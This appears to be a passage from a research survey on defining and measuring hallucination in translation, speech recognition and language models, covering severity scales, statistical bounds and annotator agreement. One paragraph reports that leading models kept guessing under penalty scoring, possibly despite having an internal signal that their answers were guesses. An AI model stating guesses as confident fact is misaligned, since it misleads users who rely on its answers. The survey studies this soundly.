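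In MQM, annotators choose an error's category and severity independently, so an addition can be minor and a mistranslation major. On the severity view, the category would instead depend on the severity. Dale and colleagues considered MQM unsuitable for their work because it doesn't distinguish hallucinations and omissions from other errors. This is true of the total score, but less true of the labels in Freitag and colleagues' version, which include both additions and omissions. "Addition" is still a broader category than hallucination, because it would also cover a translator helpfully replacing "its" with "North Korea".

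### Extent, meaning and harm

"Severe" can refer to the amount of text that is wrong, to the change in meaning or to the consequences. HalOmi uses the amount of text. Its guidelines define three levels of hallucination, and the same levels apply to omissions:

- *Word-level*: one or two words.
- *Partial*: at least three words, but not all of them.
- *Full*: all the words, except perhaps one or two.

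In one full hallucination from HalOmi, the system translated a fragment of a time stamp into a Spanish sentence about a bill on social security. This example fits Dale and colleagues' description of hallucinations and omissions as tending to be "catastrophic errors".

In another example, the English input is "Bye," and the Spanish output is "Hasta luego, amigo." The annotators marked "amigo" as hallucinated because nothing in the English corresponds to it. The reader still learns that someone said goodbye, and the slightly friendlier tone would rarely cause harm. In a third example, a translation calls Newt Gingrich a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, where the English has only "the House". The annotators marked "de Representantes" as hallucinated, even though the addition is correct.

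Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their levels count words and do not measure how far the meaning has changed. Very short outputs can also fit more than one level. "Amigo" is word-level because it is a single word, but it also fits the guidelines' description of a full hallucination because it makes up all but two of the words in the translation.

MQM does roughly the opposite, basing severity mainly on meaning. Freitag and colleagues ignored the length of an error because they thought it added little once they knew the category and severity. An invented word and an invented ten-word clause can each receive a 5-point penalty, although they would fall on different levels in HalOmi.

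### Harm in Whisper's transcripts

In the best-known study of harm, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, on 13,140 short recordings of American English speakers. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others were controls. They answered standard interview questions, retold fairy tales and described pictures.

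Koenecke and colleagues expected invented text to change from one run to the next, so in April and May 2023 they ran every recording through Whisper twice. They used a program to pick out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the reference transcript. In one of these, the speaker says "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts begin "Take the bread and add butter", but one continues with softened butter in a large mixing bowl and the other with sticks dipped in egg wash.

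The researchers then checked the candidates by hand and confirmed invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained invented text, about 1.2% of the total. The researchers note that this is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that was the same in both runs. Stock phrases such as "Thank you for watching" seem especially likely to be missed.

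To assess harm, Koenecke and colleagues sorted the 312 transcripts by theme into nine types under three headings. They found violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes in 19% of the transcripts, and made-up names, relationships or health conditions in 13%. The third heading, "false authority", includes web links and phrases typical of video presenters, and accounted for 8%. In all, 38% of the transcripts had at least one of these harms.

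The 38% reflects a judgment about the harm the words could do, for example in a court record or a patient's notes, not a count of people who were hurt. It also depends on which categories count as harm. "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella is counted under false authority, because it suggests that the speaker is a video presenter. Without that category, the share would still be about 30%.

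In early 2023, Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that had led to invented text that December, after an update, only 12 still did.

The other 62% matter more for the severity view. Those transcripts contained invented text without any of the listed harms, and some were nearly faithful. In one, a sentence about Cinderella arriving at the ball is followed by another repeating that she arrives in her prettiest dress. Koenecke and colleagues still counted all of them as hallucinations because they identified the inventions before considering harm.

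They think fabrications are worse than mishearings in one respect. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", whereas an invented quotation may permanently change the reader's opinion of the speaker. This is a good reason to worry about fabrications even when the word error rate is low. But the reader's ability to correct a mishearing makes it harmless only if the reader notices it.

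### Dangerous slips

*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that no reader could correct from the transcript alone. The speaker says "take the medication" and the recogniser writes "skip the medication". One word in three is wrong, and the advice is reversed. The example is illustrative and does not come from a real system. It is also an imperfect case of ordinary error, because "take" and "skip" don't sound much alike, and an annotator who looked only for similar sounds might call "skip" an invention. Writing "fifty milligrams" for "fifteen milligrams" would make the same point with words that do sound alike.

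Koudounas and colleagues score invented words and changes in meaning separately, and the two scores can rank errors differently. In one of their test pairs, written by GPT-4o, "They are playing chess outside" gains the words "with magical stones". In another, "He painted the fence" becomes "He destroyed the fence". The chess sentence contains the plainer invention, and it has the higher word error rate, 60% against 25%, and the higher score for invented or altered words. But the fence sentence scores far higher for changed meaning, 0.66 against 0.29.

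The table compares four of the cases.

| Output | Extent | Effect on meaning | Potential harm | Invented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Amigo" added to a goodbye | One word | Hardly any | Hardly any | Yes |
| "Skip" for "take" the medication | One word | Reversed | Serious | Usually not |
| Friendly staff in place of mobile phones | Whole sentence | Lost | Depends on the use | Yes |
| Whisper adds "so he killed a number of people" to a story about an umbrella | Long passage | Greatly changed | Serious | Yes |

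Harm and effect on meaning can't define fabrication, since the medication error ranks above "amigo" on both. A defender of the severity view could reply that only extent matters, which would make "amigo" a very small fabrication. This fits the examples better, but HalOmi's scale counts hallucinated words, so annotators must already have decided which words are hallucinated, using the three questions about a connection to the source. Grades in other datasets, such as the severity grades in HALAS and the "benign" label in FaithBench, also presuppose the category that the severity view was meant to replace, though they are useful for deciding which fabrications to fix first.

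### Hallucination as a special case of error

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), of OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, also argue that hallucinations need no special explanation, but their argument is mathematical and does not rely on severity. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they call hallucinations "an important special case" of the errors that language models produce. They argue that a model will produce falsehoods wherever it would be bad at telling true statements from false ones, even if its training data contain no falsehoods.

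The argument concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, *V*, and a set of errors, *E*. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to *E*. They then relate this to a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid:

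1. Half the items in the test are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution. The other half are errors picked at random from *E*.
2. The language model serves as the judge. An item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" otherwise.
3. The share of items that this judge gets wrong is errᵢᵢᵥ.

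For any base model trained on valid text,

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between how often texts above the threshold occur in the training distribution and how often the model generates them. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its fit to the training text by rescaling its probabilities.

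The judge can go wrong in two ways, and each leads to errors when the model generates text. It accepts an error when the model gives that error a fairly high probability, so the model will sometimes produce it. It rejects a valid text when the model gives that text a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution, and most of those it generates will be errors, because errors far outnumber valid texts. The factor of 2 appears because valid texts and errors each make up half the test.

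If a model is asked for someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364, or about 0.005. Suppose the judge is wrong about 30% of the items and δ is 0.01. By the formula, the model must then give a false birthday at least about 58% of the time (0.60 − 0.005 − 0.01).

The same formula covers spelling mistakes. Models learn spelling patterns well, so the judge is rarely wrong and the bound is close to zero. In this theory, an invented birthday and a misspelled greeting are both errors, but they differ in how easily a model can learn to recognise them.

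### Facts that appear once in the training data

No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a model can learn them only one by one. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues replace the judge's error rate with the *singleton rate*, sr, which one could calculate from the training data. It is the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays are given only once, about a fifth of new birthday questions will probably concern people whose birthdays are not given at all. The training text usually gives a date when it mentions a birthday, so a model that imitates the text will also give dates for people whose birthdays the text omits, and those dates will nearly always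 be wrong.

With at least 99% probability, for *N* training statements,

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where min |*E*꜀| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

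The exact guarantee is somewhat weaker. Suppose the training data contain 10 million birthday statements, of which 2 million are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.20, and the formula subtracts a second term of about 0.005 and a third of about 0.042, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 15% of its answers wrong. At the same singleton rate, a billion statements would raise this minimum to about 19%. With only 100,000 statements, the third term is 0.33, which exceeds the singleton rate, so the formula no longer guarantees any errors.

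Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate as low as roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for large amounts of data. The bound also fits the common experience that models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears many times in their training data.

### What the proof leaves open

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as a special case of error, but their theory has no degrees of error. A response is either valid or not, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout. They acknowledge this and suggest that counting the falsehoods would be natural for long texts. Their proof therefore supports the claim that hallucinations are errors, which few researchers deny, but not the claim that they sit at one end of a spectrum.

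Kalai and colleagues' definition of hallucination also covers mistakes that many people wouldn't call inventions. In ten attempts, the language model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. They attribute this hallucination to a poor model, since DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out first, counts correctly. Under most of the definitions based on missing knowledge, the error looks more like a slip.

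In a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put more weight on a difference, writing that their approach clarifies how hallucinations "differ statistically from more regular errors such as misspellings". Errors are unavoidable for one-off facts but avoidable for recurring patterns such as grammar. This restores a sort of boundary between types of fact, but the boundary is gradual, since a birthday may appear in the training data once, twice or a thousand times. It also does not classify individual outputs, because a model can misstate a date that appears a thousand times and correctly guess an unfamiliar one.

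The proof is least informative about what happens inside a model, because it depends only on the probabilities of the model's outputs and not on its design. Kalai and colleagues build the judge in the Is-It-Valid test mathematically from those probabilities, and the model need not carry out any such check before it answers. Two models could match in the probability they give every sentence even if only one had an internal signal that marks unfamiliar names. The bound would be the same for both, so it cannot show whether fabrication and ordinary error come from different processes.

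### Replies and rival explanations

Some researchers object to using "hallucination" so broadly. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) does not accept "arbitrary types of errors" as hallucination. The paper is responding to a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must sometimes be wrong, but its objection also applies to Kalai and colleagues, who allow *E* to be any set of errors. In the 2026 version, they explain that they study an abstract set of errors to avoid disputes over definitions.

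*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer may fail to match the reference because it is a correct one the testers forgot to list, or because it repeats a common human misconception. A failed match therefore doesn't establish that a model hallucinated, or why. Misconceptions also fall outside the main proof, which assumes error-free training data, although Kalai and colleagues expect real data to increase errors.

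*Innovation* (2026) examines the 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala on which the singleton bound builds, and separates two claims in it: that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and that its hallucination rate is about equal to the probability of facts missing from the training data. One form of the 2024 bound becomes vacuous when the training text is too large relative to the number of missing facts, unless one makes a further assumption about how probable those facts are. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) instead derives hallucination from limited storage, by studying how much memory a program needs to decide whether an item belongs to a known set. The two explanations are compatible, but the first attributes hallucination to gaps in the training data and the second to limits on what the model can store.

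Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that all language models must hallucinate. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. They argue that assistants keep guessing after further training because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

When a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong, abstaining to avoid errors also means withholding correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated model that is well calibrated and wrong 25% of the time. To bring its errors down to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, or about 39 of the 75 it would get right out of 100 questions. Calibration means only that the model's confidence is right on average, not that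 its wrong answers come with lower confidence than its right ones.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, would abstain when the instructions stated the scoring rule. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Under one rule, a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right answer earned, so answering made sense only with more than 75% confidence. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at this penalty and a higher one, all four still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering. Either they had no reliable internal signal of which answers were guesses, or they had one and didn't act on it.

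## Whether annotators draw the line in the same place

If fabrication differs in kind from ordinary error, and the difference shows in the text, two annotators should nearly always sort the same outputs the same way. If fabrication is only the severe end of ordinary error, they should agree about small slips and wholly invented sentences, and disagree about the outputs in between. The view based on missing knowledge makes no clear prediction, because annotators can't see what a model has learned, only whether it sounded sure.

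### Clear extremes and a disputed middle

Guerreiro and colleagues, whose taxonomy separates detached translations from ordinary errors, had both translators label the same 400 randomly chosen translations. The table gives the kappa for each judgment.

| Judgment | Status in the taxonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Hallucination | 0.89 |
| Loop | Hallucination | 0.86 |
| Omission | Ordinary error | 0.73 |
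| Correct or incorrect | | 0.62 |
| Strongly detached | Hallucination | 0.45 |
| Wrong name or date | Ordinary error | 0.42 |

As the severity view predicts, annotator agreement is high for the extreme cases and low for strong detachment, which lies between full detachment and mistranslation. But agreement is lowest for wrong names and dates, which the taxonomy places well inside ordinary error, so closeness to the boundary can't be the only thing that lowers agreement.

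The figures also rest on few cases. If the 400 translations had the same make-up as the whole collection, about 14 were fully detached and 11 strongly detached. If each translator marked 14 as fully detached, 12 in common would give a kappa of 0.85, and 13 would give 0.93. If each marked 11 as strongly detached, only five in common would give a kappa of 0.44. Even with so few cases, that is a large difference in overlap.

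When only one translator called a translation strongly detached, the other must have labelled it fully detached, a loop, or not a hallucination. By the same estimates, they seldom disagreed about full detachment or loops, so at least half of these disagreements were probably about whether the translation was a hallucination at all.

Disagreement between annotators doesn't prove that the boundary between error and fabrication is gradual, because two translators could agree about every word of a sentence and still disagree about which single label it deserves. The translation that kept "Stockholm" and invented a hotel, for example, contains a correct word and a good deal of fabricated text.

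More votes on each output would better test whether outputs fall into two kinds. If they do, nearly all the votes on most outputs should go one way, whereas a continuous scale should produce many split votes. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition for hallucination detectors, collected five votes on each of 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or write definitions. The organisers warn that five is a small number and that a larger pool might have produced two clearer peaks in the distribution of votes. Even if every output had a definite right answer and each annotator independently found it 90% of the time, all five would agree on only about 59% of the outputs.

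### Marking phrases and grading severity

Annotators can mark the faulty phrases in a mixed sentence instead of giving the whole sentence one label. They then have to decide whether there is a fault and where it begins and ends. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that this requires separate measures of agreement because there is no fixed list of items to label.

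F1 measures agreement between two annotators as twice the number of matching phrases divided by the total number they marked. If one annotator marks ten phrases and the other marks twelve, and nine of them overlap, F1 is 18/22, or 0.82. If only exact matches count, and five phrases have the same beginning and end, F1 is 10/22, or 0.45. *LQM* (2026), which adapts the MQM method of grading translation errors, reports an F1 of 0.82 for overlapping phrases and 0.44 for exact matches on 377 items that two people annotated. The annotators usually found the same faults but marked different boundaries.

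Where the annotators' phrases overlapped, kappa was 0.68 for the broad category of error and 0.43 for its severity. This counts against defining fabrication for annotators as error beyond some point on a scale of severity. They would have to place errors on that scale consistently, and these annotators were more consistent in naming the kind of error. The difference is smaller without the correction for chance, at 0.66 for category and 0.63 for severity, and agreement on finer types of error was only 0.48.

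Barański and colleagues used five runs of GPT-4o mini to grade the severity of the speech recognition hallucinations in their collection, HALAS. The kappa they report for these grades, above 0.79, therefore measures how consistently one model grades across runs.

### Summaries and the question of support

Most annotators of summaries decide whether the source supports a statement. Bao and colleagues allowed for some of the expected disagreement in FaithBench, their 2024 collection of 660 summaries by ten language models, by giving annotators four grades. Annotators could choose "consistent" for text that the source supports, "benign" for acceptable additions, "questionable" for disputed cases, and "unwanted" for clear hallucinations that are not benign.

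Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, graded individual phrases in the summaries, with two or three assigned to each summary. A summary took the worst grade that the annotator had given to any part of it. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.748 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" classes, 0.679 when "benign" counted as consistent, and 0.58 when "questionable" became a third class.

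Alpha falls when the doubtful cases are included, partly because of how the grades are designed. To agree on "questionable", two annotators must both predict that other people will disagree about the same summary. Bao and colleagues concede that agreement on the two intermediate grades is low and that the taxonomy needs more work.

Where the line falls affects how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. When questionable and benign cases were also counted, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh.

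*TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) reports even lower agreement on summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings. Professional linguistic annotators judged each summary sentence consistent if the dialogue stated or implied it. Kappa was 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the meetings.

The annotators had to explain why they rejected each sentence, and their explanations show that many disagreements had little to do with an unclear boundary. Some had marked sentences as inconsistent because the summary was incomplete or had strayed from the requested topic, which the instructions did not count as inconsistency. When two annotators both rejected a sentence, their explanations meant the same thing more than 95% of the time. Low agreement can therefore come from people misapplying a clear rule. Tang and colleagues later reviewed the explanations and removed the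 false alarms, so the published labels are better than one would expect from the kappas.

Annotators would disagree about other cases no matter how careful they were. One summary stated as fact that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves, which in the interview was only a guest's opinion. The scheme also counts slight shifts of meaning as errors, such as writing "make a request" for "make a recommendation". Reasonable people can disagree about how far a summary may shift the meaning.

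Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, tried to separate such cases. They gave a language model arguments for and against a proposition, and it had to present all of them and no others. They defined a hallucination as a whole argument that the model had not been given. They classed smaller changes, such as replacing "consensus" with "unanimity", as ambiguous errors.

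Five annotators judged each of 274 responses. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.60 for hallucinations and 0.73 for omitted arguments. Hallucinations were easier to recognise than omissions in the German translations, but these figures show that this is not always so. Here annotators could check for omissions against a short list of arguments, but to identify hallucinations they had to decide whether an unfamiliar sentence was a new argument or a loose restatement of an old one.

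### Higher figures in recent work

Several studies from 2026 report much better agreement. Barański and colleagues give a kappa of 0.87 for HALAS, whose annotators listened for text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. That figure was calculated before a third person settled the disputes. It is some of the better evidence that annotators draw the line in the same place, because they had to separate hallucinations from mishearings as well as from correct text. Mishearings were probably common, since the average word error rate was 55%.

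Some features of the data made the task easier. The annotators set aside files with overlapping voices or no speech, and the arbitrator marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. On average, each recogniser's ten most common hallucinated phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations. These included "thank you" and "okay", and a listener can usually tell whether somebody said such a phrase.

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest kappas, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 17 language models, for the labelling of 14,059 Arabic answers. Two annotators labelled a false claim as a hallucination if the answer stated it as fact, and as an ordinary error if the answer expressed hesitation or a lack of knowledge.

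This seems to show that people can easily separate error from fabrication when the criterion is tone. But the final labels were only "hallucinated" and "non-hallucinated", so hedged mistakes shared a class with correct answers and have no separate kappa. If models seldom hedged, the annotators mostly had to compare confident answers with verified ones.

The verified answers settled some cases that annotators might otherwise have disputed. One question asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. He graduated from the University of Damascus, in 1945, and the model answered "1945". The annotators labelled this a hallucination because the answer leaves the false premise uncorrected, although he did graduate that year.

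Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, also had people judge unedited answers from language models. Two annotators labelled an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference or contained any false specific detail. For a question asking for the capital of France, this rule counts "Paris, founded in 1887" as a hallucination but not "I am not sure". The annotators agreed on 271 of 300 answers, for a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88).

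Valjakka and colleagues' rule has no category for ordinary factual error, so their kappa of 0.81 shows only that people can recognise a false statement. The same people would produce different labels under a different rule. If the reference says that a clear sky is blue and the model adds that the shade is cerulean, Valjakka and colleagues accept the answer, but a rule that requires support from the reference would reject it. Two pairs of annotators using different rules could therefore each agree perfectly within the pair and still contradict the other pair.

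Annotators do not always agree closely on unedited answers. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 among three annotators who judged whether answers were faithful to the documents supplied with the question. About 35% of the answers in the final collection were unfaithful. If that share also held for the answers that all three judged, pairs of annotators agreed about 75% of the time on average.

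### Planted errors

Agreement also tends to be good when researchers insert the errors themselves. In *Halluverse-M³* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a language model altered correct answers and summaries by changing a name or a relation, or by adding an unsupported statement. Two native speakers of each language saw the original and the altered text together and labelled the change. Kappa averaged 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish and 0.74 in Hindi.

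These annotators looked for differences between two versions of a text. They didn't have to search a document for support, and each text was supposed to contain exactly one planted error. The differences in agreement between languages may not mean much. *HalluVerse25* (2025), an earlier collection with edited sentences, reported the highest kappa for Turkish, at 0.81, followed by English at 0.75 and Arabic at 0.72.

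Two researchers checked 204 novel summaries in *LongNovel* for hallucinations, and their agreement on which summaries contained one was 0.90, apparently also a kappa. They agreed perfectly on which summaries contained wrong numbers and which contained fabricated events, but less, at 0.82, on which put events in the wrong order. Wrong numbers are often slips, while fabricated events are inventions, so the perfect agreement looks like direct evidence that readers can tell slips from inventions.

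The evidence that annotators agree is weaker than it looks. About half of the hallucinated summaries in the test set contain planted errors, which language models wrote from a separate prompt for each type, so the types were distinct before anyone labelled them. The researchers also compared each bad summary with a good one to filter out ambiguous cases.

### Which figures can be compared

The table collects the main results. Figures are kappas unless marked as alpha (α).

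| Study | Unit | What annotators looked for | Annotators per item | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Translated sentence | Detachment from the source | 2 | Suspicious translations, 9% hallucinated | 0.89 full, 0.45 strong |
| Barański and colleagues | Transcript | Text with no match in sound | 2, plus an arbitrator | Recognisers disagreed, about 31% hallucinated | 0.87 |
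| Bao and colleagues | Summary | Unsupported text, in four grades | 2 or 3 | Automatic detectors disagreed | α 0.75 to 0.58 |
| Tang and colleagues | Summary sentence | Text the dialogue doesn't state or imply | 2 | Unedited summaries | 0.42 and 0.34 |
| Chang and colleagues | Response | A whole argument not supplied | 5 | Unedited responses | α 0.60 |
| *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* | Answer | Text unfaithful to documents | 3 | Little overlap with human answers, 35% unfaithful | 0.46 |
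| Valjakka and colleagues | Answer | A contradiction or false detail | 2 | Random questions, 45% hallucinated | 0.81 |
| Alansari and colleagues | Answer | A false claim presented as fact | 2 | Questions that reliably trigger hallucinations | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| *LongNovel* | Summary | Any of eight types of error | 2 | Pairs of good and bad summaries, many errors planted | 0.90 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Edited text | The planted error and its type | 2 | Every text edited | 0.74 to 0.83 |

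Comparisons within a study are the safest because the same people applied the same rules to the same texts. The gap between full and strong detachment and the fall in alpha in FaithBench both come from such comparisons.

The most comparable data across studies are the two sets of unedited answers, which have kappas of 0.81 and 0.46. Hallucinations are fairly common in both, so their frequency doesn't explain the gap. One pair of annotators could usually check a specific fact against a short reference answer, while the other group had to compare an answer with whole documents. The second collection also favoured answers that shared few words with the human-written ones, which may have made them harder to judge.

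Only three of the ten studies (Guerreiro et al., Barański et al. and Alansari et al.) gave annotators a rule for separating fabrication from ordinary error in general. The others mostly measured whether annotators agreed that something was false or unsupported. Ranking all ten by their agreement figures would mix two questions.

### How the frequency of fabrication changes kappa

Comparing kappas can mislead even when the tasks are identical, if fabrications are more common in one sample. The two annotators who agreed on 90 of 100 faulty transcripts had a kappa of only 0.44 because each labelled ten as fabrications. Suppose that in a second sample they again agree on 90 of 100, but each labels 50 as fabrications, with 45 in common. Chance agreement falls from 0.82 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa rises to (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

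| Fabrications labelled by each | In common | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Valjakka and colleagues' annotators agreed slightly more often on questions from the trivia set than on the whole sample (90.9% against 90.3%), but kappa was slightly lower (0.80 against 0.81). Hallucinations were rarer in the trivia answers.

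Statisticians often call this a defect of kappa, and some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, shown in the last column of the table. AC1 assumes that little agreement arises by chance when one label dominates. For the boundary of fabrication, though, the lower kappa reflects an important difference between the samples. In the first sample, each annotator rejected half of the fabrications the other had labeled, compared with a tenth in the second.

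The agreement coefficient AC1 can be high even when annotators never agree on the rarer label. In *PerHalluEval* (2025), three annotators checked 8,000 Persian texts that were supposed to contain hallucinations, and AC1 was 0.89 for answers and 0.91 for summaries. A majority confirmed the hallucination in 96% of the answers and 98% of the summaries. If two annotators each flagged 96 of 100 texts, and each passed four that the other flagged, AC1 would be 0.91, but kappa would be slightly below zero because they would never agree that a text had no hallucination.

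*CrossHallu* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with a human expert's on 180 answers, measuring agreement with both kappa and AC1. Both were 0.82, so a lopsided sample was not responsible for the result.

Researchers who fill a sample with likely fabrications tend to raise kappa even if their annotators are no better at the task. They usually have good reason to do so, since a random sample of modern translations might contain almost no fabrications. But selecting for hard cases can lower agreement. FaithBench selected for them by choosing summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

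### Training, discussion and review

Annotators can also come to agree because somebody has taught them where the line is. Dale and colleagues required the professional translators who worked on HalOmi to pass a test of 15 translations before they labelled any real data:

- three full hallucinations;
- four partial hallucinations;
- two word-level hallucinations;
- five mistranslations;
- one incomprehensible sentence.

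The pass mark was 96%. If each translation was marked either right or wrong, candidates had to get all 15 right, since 14 out of 15 is 93%. Those who failed got detailed feedback and one more try, and the agency replaced anyone who failed again.

The test was sensible quality control and probably removed many careless mistakes, but it also removed anyone who persistently saw a mistranslation where the linguists who wrote it saw a hallucination. Agreement among the remaining annotators can therefore show that the guidelines are teachable, but not that untrained readers would put the boundary in the same place.

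Discussion has a similar effect. The FaithBench annotators first worked alone, with agreement sometimes as low as 0, and then met to resolve their differences, which raised it considerably. Bao and colleagues encouraged them to stand by their judgments if they were confident, and attribute the low initial agreement to hallucinations that even experienced people miss. If they are right, the discussion corrected oversights. It may also have persuaded some annotators to accept a colleague's idea of what counts as a hallucination, and the final alpha doesn't separate the two effects.

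In some projects, the second annotator reviews the first one's labels instead of labelling the answers independently. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), four subject experts labelled Arabic answers, and two research assistants then checked the completed records. Kappa between experts and reviewers was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 for its detailed type. Reviewers who see a label, a marked phrase and an explanation may accept a doubtful decision they would not have made on their own.

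Some evidence suggests that explanations sway reviewers. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers settled disagreements between the original human labels for summaries and labels from language models. They usually sided with the models, especially when the models' labels came with detailed reasons that pointed to particular phrases. The models may often have been right, since a good explanation can draw attention to an error that everyone had overlooked. But the reviewers might have reached different verdicts without the explanations.

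HalOmi's labels also come from one translator per language, with a second reviewing the work. In the hockey example, a reviewer who could see how two goals became "two awards" would have no reason to object to the first translator leaving those words unmarked. A reviewer who couldn't might still defer to the first translator, who had seen the connection.

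## Whether automatic scores can tell the two apart

If fabrications were simply very large errors, a score that ranks outputs by quality would be enough to find them, because they would rank below ordinary errors and one cut-off would separate the two. If fabrications are a different kind of thing, some could score well and some ordinary errors could score very badly.

If a score ranks fabrications wrongly, that alone doesn't refute the severity view, because the score may be a poor measure of severity. For example, word error rate (WER) can be higher for a harmless loop than for the passage about Annabel.

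### Frieske and Shi's rule

Frieske and Shi combine three scores to decide whether a transcript is a hallucination:

1. A program computes the WER against the reference transcript. Only transcripts above 30% go further.
2. It turns the transcript and the reference into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes the cosine similarity of the two. A value below 0.2 counts as unrelated.
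3. It computes the transcript's *perplexity*, a measure of how hard a language model finds it to predict the words. A value below 200 counts as fluent.

For an output vector **o** and a reference vector **r**, and for a transcript of *n* words to which the language model gives probability *P*, the last two scores are

$$\cos(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{o} \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{o}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|} \qquad \text{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{P}\right)^{1/n}$$

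The "millimeter" and Captain Lake transcripts both pass the first step, with WERs of 50% and 283% respectively, so similarity in meaning has to separate them. Loops usually score high on similarity because they contain words that the speaker said. Perplexity is used mainly to exclude strings of random words.

Frieske and Shi also tested whether WER can be used to identify recognisers that are prone to hallucinate. They trained one recogniser on 360 hours of audiobooks, and others on the same recordings plus about 8% extra material with the wrong transcripts. When every mismatched pair was different, the average WER rose only from 11.4% to 13.9%, but the recogniser hallucinated more when noise preceded the speech. When the extra material consisted of ten mismatched pairs repeated many times, WER rose to 15.4%, but the typical failure was looping.

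The thresholds are less well supported than the general idea. Frieske and Shi chose them by looking at where these recognisers' scores clustered, and most of the recognisers had been trained on deliberately corrupted data. They acknowledge that the thresholds depend on the dataset.

### The rule against human labels

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* applied the same thresholds to other recognisers and compared the results with human labels. The researchers collected 500 transcripts with a WER above 60% and shuffled 50 of them to create artificial hallucinations. Two annotators from a pool of 20 labelled each transcript. Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also served as judges.

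| Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two annotators | 0.71 |
| Annotator and GPT-4o mini | 0.60 |
| Annotator and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 |
| Annotator and Frieske and Shi's rule | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini and Frieske and Shi's rule | 0.10 |

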